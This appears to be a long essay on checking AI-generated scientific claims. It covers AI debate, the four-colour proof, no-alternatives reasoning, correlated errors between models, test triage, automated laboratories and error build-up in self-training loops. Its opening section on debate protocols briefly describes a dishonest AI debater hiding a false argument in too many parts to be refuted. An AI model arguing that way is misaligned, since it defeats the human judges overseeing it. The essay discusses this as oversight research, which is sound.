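In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should debate in front of a human judge. Suppose one of them says that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, and the other denies it. The first must then state a sum for each half of the list, and the two sums must add up to 50,000. If the total is wrong, at least one of these sums is wrong. The opponent points to a half with a wrong sum, the first debater splits it again, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single number that the judge can look up. In a small experiment, the judge was a program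 that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing programs chose which pixels to show it.

The 2018 theory allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have needed more than was practical. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described debates that an honest system can win with a modest amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But a dishonest debater could still make a false argument with so many parts that the honest one could not find the mistake. In 2025 the same researchers proposed that one system divide a claim into parts while the other estimates the probability of each. Their guarantee holds only if the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in these probabilities.

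All these methods end with something the judge can check. Two agents debating whether a compound reduces liver scarring might narrow their disagreement to whether it binds to a certain receptor. The judge can look up the measurement if it is in an archive, but if nobody has made it, a laboratory has to. Debate could still save a lot of work, because one small experiment might settle a dispute over an argument with a thousand premises. But the judge never examines the premises that both sides accept, and two copies of the same model may share a false belief about livers.

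### The four-colour dispute

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, and a computer took more than a thousand hours to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could survey all of it. He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues began to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. People believed the four-colour result partly because they had evidence that the computer worked, much as a physicist has evidence that an instrument works. Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem from experience and not by reason alone.

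Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, disagreed in a 1998 paper. Seeing a proof on paper gives a reader access to it, but is not one of the proof's premises. Burge thought people are also entitled to accept what an intelligible source presents as true, unless they have a reason for doubt, because intelligible messages normally come from a rational source. On his view, someone can know a theorem independently of experience whether she learns it from a computer or from another mathematician.

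Burge's argument works better for a proof checker than for a language model, because there is good reason to doubt that a model's fluent prose indicates sound reasoning. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, so readers could take bad writing as a warning, and that AI has "broken that signal".

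Neither philosopher doubted the theorem. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof of it in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. This made an undetected error much less likely, but people still could not survey the proof. Tymoczko's question about what kind of knowledge people have therefore remained after the practical question of whether to believe the result was settled.

### Checked but not understood

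Heidari and Mohseni call a finding "verified" when it has passed a check that the community accepts, and "understood" when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. They point out that mathematicians came to accept the four-colour proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. An AI proof may have no strategy that anyone understands. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

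A theorem can be true even if nobody understands it, but people who cannot follow the proof will struggle to identify its main idea or adapt it to another problem. They may also find it harder to notice when someone has misapplied the result. When proofs are easy to check, a backlog of results that nobody understands can therefore build up. If one mathematician took a month to understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, she would need 60 years to understand them all, and there would presumably be many more by then. To manage this backlog, Heidari and Mohseni want papers to state whether anyone can explain an AI result and whether an argument depends on a result that nobody can explain. They would give priority to explaining findings that many others depend on or whose failure would do serious damage.

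The obvious objection is that explaining results takes money and time that could go into finding new cures. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors need not wait for an explanation before using a treatment that has passed clinical trials, as with lithium. In an exceptional emergency, they would even let a democratic decision suspend the requirement of understanding for the research itself. They admit that explaining results would still take some money and time away from finding cures.

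Another objection is that scientists already depend on experts. Heidari and Mohseni reply that an expert can explain and defend a result, while perhaps nobody may be able to do this for an AI result. They do not count the AI system itself as a member of the scientific community because, they argue, understanding serves human purposes only when humans have it. This will not persuade someone who thinks that science aims at understanding by anyone, since Heidari and Mohseni have defined its aim as *human* understanding. Their more practical reason is, again, that AI systems need independent checks.

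They also consider an AI that knows human values perfectly and could choose research questions better than people do. They compare this to predicting an election with certainty, which would not remove the need to vote. This argument concerns who should direct science and does not bear on whether the results are true.

### Reasons to trust an untested theory

String theory describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings and offers a way to unite gravity with the other forces. Physicists expect its most distinctive effects at energies about 10<sup>15</sup> times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. They have developed the theory intensively since the 1980s without being able to test it directly, so it is an earlier, smaller-scale case of theory advancing faster than experiments can check it.

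Richard Dawid, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, argued in a 2013 book that physicists nevertheless have three kinds of reason to trust it:

- They have searched hard for another theory that does the same job and have not found a satisfactory one.
- Earlier theories in the same tradition that seemed to have no alternative did well when experiments caught up. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, for instance, and found it in 2012.
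- String theory explains things that it was not designed to explain. Physicists first developed it to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together and later discovered that it included gravity.

None of these arguments is a test of string theory, but all depend on facts about the world, including how well physicists have searched and how earlier theories turned out. The argument from earlier theories is like judging a source by its track record.

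Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger turned the argument from missing alternatives into a theorem in 2015. Let *H* be the theory and *F* the fact that scientists have looked for alternatives without finding any. The argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody knows how many satisfactory alternatives to *H* exist, so a reasonable person gives some probability to several possible numbers.
2. The fewer alternatives there are, the more likely it is that *H* makes correct predictions.
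3. The fewer alternatives there are, the more likely it is that a search will find none. The search may also fail because the problem is very hard, but the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
4. The failed search is relevant to *H* only through the number of alternatives. Someone who already knew that number would learn nothing more about *H* from the failure.
5. The failed search makes small numbers of alternatives more probable, and this makes *H* more probable:

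*P*(*H* | *F*) > *P*(*H*)

The proof is valid, but it does not show how large the increase is. Suppose that *H* has either no alternatives, in which case it is certainly right, or nine, in which case it has one chance in ten. The result then depends on two further assumptions:

| Initial probability that there are no alternatives | Probability that the search would miss all nine | Probability of *H* before the search | Probability of *H* after it fails |
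|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 28% | 55% |
| 20% | 90% | 28% | 30% |
| 1% | 25% | 11% | 13% |

A failed search for alternatives to a theory is strong evidence for it only if the search would probably have found any that existed. Stanford's examples of unconceived alternatives suggest that scientists often miss them. Dawid uses the record of earlier theories to argue that physicists search more reliably than Stanford's examples suggest, but that record includes failures as well as successes such as the Higgs boson.

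The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk attacked such reasoning in *Nature* in 2014. They argued that a theory must be falsifiable to be scientific, and that experiments had refuted many beautiful theories, such as the steady-state theory of the universe. Dawid replied that he was not proposing to replace experiments, which remain the stronger form of support. His argument also does not rest on beauty, but the refuted theories Ellis and Silk cited are relevant to his second argument, because an untested theory's chances depend on how many similar theories failed.

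The physicist Carlo Rovelli objected to the word "confirmation". Scientists generally call a theory confirmed when they can rely on it, while Bayesians count any increase in probability as confirmation, even the rise from 28% to 30% in the table. Rovelli also works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, so he is unlikely to accept that string theory has no alternatives. The philosopher Frank Cabrera suggested in 2021 that both sides had confused reasons for believing a theory with reasons for working on it. He seems right about much of the dispute, since a physicist can have excellent reasons to spend ten years on a theory that is probably false.

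The no-alternatives argument also gives little support to claims from a source that makes 10,000 of them a year. Generations of physicists have looked for alternatives to string theory, but nobody has done the same for most of these claims. Agents could search for alternatives cheaply, but their failure to find any would be weak evidence that none exist if the agents tended to overlook the same ideas.

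### When agreement is evidence

Untested claims may still agree with one another, or several sources may make the same claim. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined unreliable witnesses who tell the same story without having spoken to one another. None of them deserves much trust alone, but their agreement makes the story probable, because they are unlikely to have all invented the same story by coincidence.

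Suppose that there are ten equally likely explanations for a drug's effect. Each source picks the right one 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong ones at random. The table shows the probability that an explanation is right if all the sources choose it:

| Sources that agree | Independent sources | The others copy the first | Independent, but no better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
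| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 86% | 30% | 10% |

The philosopher Erik Olsson emphasised in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement between sources raises the probability of a claim only if the sources are at least partly independent and each is already somewhat credible. This is a problem for philosophers who hoped that coherence could justify beliefs with no initial credibility.

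Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that even these conditions do not guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true. Suppose stories A and B each consist of three claims from three independent sources. Before the sources report, each story has a 10% chance of being entirely true. Story A has a 20% chance of containing one false claim and a 70% chance of being entirely false. Story B has a 10% chance of containing one false claim and an 80% chance of containing two. If each source is ten times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, B is more probable after all three sources report their claims, at 85% against 83%. If each is only twice as likely to do so, A is more probable, at 35% against 29%, so no ranking by coherence alone can be right in both cases. Olsson similarly proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more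 coherent of two stories is more probable, other things being equal.

AI models seem to lack the independence that Lewis's witnesses had. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They used 50 papers on AI and materials science and 52 from *PLOS Biology*. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to infer the hypothesis behind them. In the other, it read the whole paper and had to propose a new hypothesis that went beyond it. Each model did each task ten times for every paper, which produced 24,480 hypotheses.

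The researchers then used another model to convert each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar these lists were. A score of 1 is the maximum. They expected the hypotheses to be similar in the first task, which has a right answer, but hoped for variety in the second. The averages for the new hypotheses were:

| Pairs of new hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
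|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. For materials science, ten answers from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, while one answer from each of ten models amounted to 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Someone who asked ten models for alternatives to a theory and got none would therefore have searched only slightly more widely than someone who asked one model ten times.

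Some of the similarity may arise because the researchers told the models to start from a gap or open question identified in the paper. The researchers did not give the task to human scientists, who might also have converged. They also did not test whether any of the hypotheses were true, and good sources often agree because they are right.

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistake. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one set of test questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two sources in the example of ten explanations shared errors at that rate because one sometimes copied the other, their agreement would raise the probability from 30% to only about 35%, instead of 62%.

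As with repeated tests, agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen ways of working out how many molecules are in a given amount of a substance. The methods drew on phenomena as different as the jostling of particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, yet their results were close, which helped persuade scientists that atoms exist. An AI system could search the literature for similar agreements that nobody has noticed, but those agreements would still depend on measurements, as each of Perrin's figures did.

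## Choosing what to test and accepting the rest provisionally

Scientists could accept that laboratories will never test every claim, rather than look for a substitute for tests. They would rank the claims, test the most promising or important ones, and label the rest by how thoroughly anyone has checked them. Meanwhile, they would build more capacity for testing.

*The Verification Bottleneck*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes three mechanisms. "Epistemic triage" uses prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide what people should check first. "Verification cascades" put claims through several levels of checking and give each a status based on how deeply it was checked. The third mechanism extends the idea of provisional knowledge to claims made by AI, with explicit conditions for moving a claim from one status to another.

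### What ranking can gain

As before, let *b* be the share of claims that are true and *C* the number of tests a year. Laboratories that pick claims at random will test about *b* × *C* true ones. With a perfect ranking, every test would go to a true claim, so the gain is at most

*C* / (*b* × *C*) = 1/*b*

This is a factor of two if half the claims are true. If 2% are true, it is 50, but 10,000 claims would then include only 200 true ones, too few to fill 500 tests. Perfect choice would reach all 200 in a year, only 20 times as many as the 10 that random choice would reach. Whatever the value of *b*, a year's ranking can't improve on random testing by more than the ratio of claims to tests, because random testing already reaches one in 20 of the true claims.

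Ranking candidates does not make any individual test faster. For example, cells grow at the same speed whether the compound applied to them was ranked first or last.

The limit applies to the number of truths, not their value. If one true claim in a hundred is worth more than the rest combined, counting truths understates the benefit of finding that one early. People also test claims for different reasons. Someone who wants a long list of validated truths should test claims that are already 95% likely, although the results will seldom change anyone's mind. Someone who wants to prevent damage should test a doubtful claim that 200 others depend on. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) takes the second view and would direct scarce human checking to uncertain, consequential and neglected research. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) expects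 agents to recognise which results need a human reviewer and to explain why. That would save reviewers much time, but an agent would not flag a result it was confidently wrong about.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays one dollar if a claim passes a test, so a price of 70 cents suggests a probability of about 70%. Michael Gordon and colleagues reported in 2021 that such markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 103 attempts to replicate findings in the social and behavioural sciences. But a contract can pay out only if someone runs the test. One solution is to test a few randomly chosen claims and cancel the contracts on the others. Anomaly detection is harder to use for ranking, because a result that conflicts with everything else in a field may be either a mistake or a breakthrough.

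### How rankings have fared

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist has had some success in choosing drugs. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford compared his choices with the system's. The researchers grew miniature livers from human stem cells and used a signalling protein to trigger scarring. The cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars, carried a fluorescent label, so the researchers could watch scarring develop.

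Co-Scientist had suggested three targets among the proteins that regulate gene activity. Drugs against two of them, HDAC and BRD4, blocked scarring without poisoning the cells. A drug against the third, DNMT1, was toxic and did not reduce scarring. Peltz had picked two other targets from the literature, and drugs against those did not work either. Co-Scientist's picks did better, but five targets is a very small sample. If the same five had been divided at random, three to Co-Scientist and two to Peltz, Co-Scientist would have received both of the successful ones 30% of the time.

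The most useful of the successful drugs may be vorinostat, an HDAC inhibitor that doctors already use against cancer. Guan and colleagues acknowledge limited earlier evidence for it, including reduced scarring in rodents. *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option* describes a 2021 study in which vorinostat made collagen genes less active in human liver cells. This earlier evidence makes Co-Scientist's proposal less original, but it also shows that the system picked out a lead scientists had neglected, as a ranking should. The miniature livers contained no immune cells, and many drugs that looked good in earlier laboratory models of liver scarring have failed in patients.

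Gottweis and colleagues tried the system on acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in culture. The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this disease. Experts chose three of these, and one worked. In both cases people selected from the top of the list, and nobody tested bottom-ranked or randomly chosen drugs for comparison, so the results don't show how much the ranking helped.

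Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses through a tournament in which models debate them in pairs, and it gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, like those used in chess. Across 203 research questions, the ratings rose as the system spent more time computing. When experts ranked the answers of four AI systems to 11 questions, however, Co-Scientist's average position was 2.36, the best of the four but close to the 2.5 that a random order would give.

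A good ranking also has to account for the time and money a test requires. Infobae's summary of a September 2026 feature in *Nature* describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken the protein clusters she wanted to target for the drug. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded 107. The remaining strategy was to glue the clusters together until the cell could no longer read the DNA, the opposite of the usual plan of dissolving them. Her colleague said they had never thought of anything like it. Some weeks later, Pertl repeated the request but added the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, and Co-Scientist found no viable hypothesis.

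The time needed to test claims can reverse a ranking based on how likely they are to be true. Suppose one claim has a 60% chance of being true and takes a year to test, while others each have a 20% chance and take a week. In the year needed to test the first claim, a laboratory could test 52 of the others and expect to find about ten that are true.

Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang examined how well opinions of research ideas hold up once the ideas are tested. In an earlier study, reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from had rated a language model's ideas for research on language processing as more novel than those of human experts. For the follow-up, published in 2025, 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea from either the model or a human expert. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed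 without knowing the idea's source. The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher. The model is now old, but the experiment also showed that the reviewers' first impressions were a poor guide to how the ideas would turn out.

Newer models are not clearly better judges. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November, two newer models scored near 50% and one scored below it. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, because the experts had not seen how the proposals turned out.

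A laboratory can check its ranking of claims by reserving some tests for claims picked at random. If 10 of 50 random claims pass (20%) and 180 of 450 top-ranked claims pass (40%), the ranking has doubled the pass rate. Without the random tests, the laboratory couldn't tell whether the 40% pass rate was due to a good ranking or to a high share of good claims overall.

### Several levels of checking

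Ranking works best when a cheap check can come before an expensive one. Suppose that 200 of a year's 10,000 claims are true. A comparison with existing data lets through 90% of the true claims and 3% of the false ones. Laboratories then test the survivors with the test used in earlier examples, which passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If the two checks err independently, the claims end up as follows:

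| Status | Number of claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10,000 | 2% |
| Failed the comparison with data | 9,526 | 0.2% |
| Passed the comparison, awaiting the laboratory | 474 | 38% |
| Passed the comparison, failed in the laboratory | 315 | 11% |
| Passed both | 159 | 91% |

The laboratories validate 144 truths and 15 falsehoods with 474 tests. If they had run 500 tests on claims picked at random, they would have validated about 8 truths and 25 falsehoods. A claim that has failed in the laboratory is still more likely to be true than one that nobody has checked, because it passed the comparison first.

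All of this depends on how well the check against existing data catches false claims. If it caught only 21% of them, the rate at which AI detects errors in manuscripts, more than 7,700 false claims would reach the laboratories, which could test only 500 claims. The same problem would arise if the existing data had already shaped the claims, because false claims would then pass far more than 3% of the time.

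A claim's status should record what kind of check it has passed. Heidari and Mohseni count a claim as verified if its authors have validated it, an independent group has replicated it, or a computer has checked a proof of it. These checks differ greatly in strength, so a user who sees only the label "verified" can't tell how well a claim has been tested. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that the memory systems of current AI agents don't even separate validated claims from speculative ones. They propose storing each claim in a record that people can inspect, with the evidence for it, the limits within which it holds, and the names of those who validated it.

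### Robots and new crystals

More laboratories would raise the rate of checking. Google DeepMind suggests that public research bodies rent out bench space to people who want to test computational predictions, though the company would benefit if the public paid to check what its agents produce. It has also set up its own laboratory in London's Francis Crick Institute, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories.

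The most ambitious plans are for a closed loop, in which an AI system proposes an experiment, a laboratory runs it, and the system revises its hypothesis based on the result. Such loops already work in computing because the experiments run on computers. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a system called ARIS that ran more than 20 experiments overnight and removed the claims that the results did not support. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that each test in biology is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. She proposes that scientists choose the experiments while the AI system keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

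Materials science tried something similar early on. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a program that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. It identified 381,000 as the most stable, calculating that they would not break down into other compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. On the same day, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where robots mixed and heated powders while software chose the recipes and interpreted the results. In 17 days, the A-Lab reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds. At that rate, one A-Lab would need about 300 years to attempt all 381,000.

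The chemists Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues re-examined the data on the 41 materials and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had not made any new ones. The software identified each product by its X-ray pattern, and many of its matches were poor. The predictions also placed each element in fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the supposed discoveries were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. Ceder replied that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who examined GNoME's predictions, found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

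The robots sped up the synthesis, but the experiments established little until experts examined the X-ray patterns. If a faster laboratory has a higher false-positive rate, it can also confirm false claims faster. Investors remained interested in automated laboratories. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead the work on GNoME, co-founded Periodic Labs in 2025 to build them, and Google DeepMind announced plans for one in Britain later that year.

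### When accepted errors become premises

An untested claim does little harm while everyone treats it as untested. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *Managing Verification Debt* that trouble begins when someone uses it to support another claim or a decision. They call the checking still to be done "verification debt" and propose "decision gates", points at which a project must stop until someone has checked the claims that the next stage relies on, or a named person has accepted the risk. Between gates, researchers could speculate freely.

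Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, give a mathematical account of how errors build up when a system learns from its own accepted claims. In each round, the system generates claims, a check accepts or rejects them, and the system adds the accepted ones to its store and retrains on it. The model uses these quantities, which can change from round to round:

- *M* is the share of the system's output that is true and new.
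- *A* is the share that is true but already in the store.
- *U* is the share that is false, so *M* + *A* + *U* = 1.
- *r* is the probability that the check accepts a new true claim.
- δ is the false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a false one.
- *f* is the share of newly accepted claims that are false, leaving out truths the store already held.

A fraction *rM* of the output consists of new truths that the check accepts, and a fraction δ*U* consists of falsehoods that it accepts. Therefore

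*f* ≈ δ*U* / (*rM* + δ*U*)

Suppose a check accepts 90% of true claims and 1% of false ones, and a system's output is 90% false claims, 1% new truths and 9% known truths. Then *rM* and δ*U* are both 0.009, so half of the new acceptances are false. Once the system has found the easier truths, new ones may make up only 0.1% of its output. With the same check and the same share of falsehoods, about 91% of new acceptances would be false.

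This is the effect of a low base rate that Ioannidis described, but here the system lowers the base rate by succeeding. To keep *f* at or below some limit *f*\*, the false-positive rate must satisfy

δ ≤ *rMf*\* / (*U*(1 − *f*\*))

For a limit of 10%, the false-positive rate in the example can be at most about 0.11% at first and 0.011% later. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap because the check must become more accurate as new truths become harder to find.

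Retraining can make matters worse by making undiscovered truths rarer in the system's output. Suppose the system rewards claims that resemble those it has accepted, and in every round an accepted claim scores higher than some undiscovered truth by at least Δ. If η is the strength of the reward, the truth becomes rarer relative to the accepted claim by a factor of at least *e*<sup>ηΔ</sup> per round. With ηΔ = 0.1, it is at least 148 times rarer after 50 rounds, and the system may never produce it, even though the accepted claim could be false. Pulling each new version back towards a fixed starting point limits this effect but does not remove errors from the store of accepted claims.

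For simplicity, the model treats claims within a round, and the verdicts on them, as independent. The formula for *f* also assumes that every new truth is equally likely to pass and that the same one seldom appears twice in a round. The model counts a false claim each time the check accepts it but a true one only once, so it exaggerates the problem if a system keeps repeating a few mistakes. The example also holds *U* and δ fixed. If the system made fewer false claims as it learned, or moved to a field with plenty of easy truths left, new acceptances would be more trustworthy.

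Most importantly, the system never withdraws anything it has accepted. In the first example, it accepts 90 new truths and 90 falsehoods out of 10,000 claims. A second, independent check of the same quality would keep 81 of the truths and about one falsehood. In the harder case, it would cut the false share of accepted claims from 91% to 10%. Retesting would take only 180 checks in the first case and 99 in the second, compared with the original 10,000. But a second check with the same weaknesses as the first would remove hardly any errors, and any false claim could do damage before its retest.

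Withdrawing a claim also helps only if people stop using it. Jodi Schneider and colleagues tracked citations of a clinical trial report on a dietary supplement, which a journal had retracted in 2008 because its data were false. Of 112 later papers that cited the report and whose wording they could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction. Celik and Al-Hashimi want a research project to keep a map of which claims depend on which, so that when one fails, every claim that depends on it goes back for review. The map could also expose claims that support only one another and have no independent evidence. An AI agent could maintain the map, though people would have to check the connections, and it would be hard to extend to papers by people who had never heard of the project.

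### Acting before the test

People often have to act before a test is finished. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this forces scientists to make value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

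The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so no single threshold for accepting "this batch is free of live virus" would suit every user. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that being confident to some degree is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. In 2000 Heather Douglas pointed out that judgments also enter earlier, when scientists describe their data. Pathologists examining the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin had disagreed about how many showed tumours.

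Jeffrey's advice works for labeling claims, because a table giving the share of true claims at each level of checking lets a chemist and a doctor draw different conclusions from the same label. But a laboratory still has to decide when to stop testing a claim, and a system that learns from accepted claims has to include or exclude each one. Rudner seems to be right about those decisions.

Suppose that someone could act on a claim now or wait for an accurate test. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *D* the cost of the delay if it is true, and *H* the harm done before people correct the mistake if it is false. Acting now is better on average if *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently if

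*p* / (1 − *p*) > *H* / *D*

In the example with two levels of checking, the odds that an unchecked claim is true are 1 to 49. A chemist could still reasonably spend an afternoon on one if it would save her three months' work. Claims that have passed only the comparison with data have odds of about 0.6 to 1, so acting on them makes sense only if an error would do less than about 0.6 times as much harm as waiting. Claims that have passed both checks have odds of about 10 to 1, which could be enough for a patient with no other treatment and little time, but not for a healthy person. If other claims will build on the one in question, *H* has to include the harm from their errors too.

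The formula also assumes that acting on a claim does not prevent the test, and that people will stop acting on the claim once it has failed. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker run another trial. The results, released in 2019, showed no benefit, but the drug kept its approval until 2023. Anyone estimating *H* for a provisional decision should therefore count the years it may take to reverse that decision.
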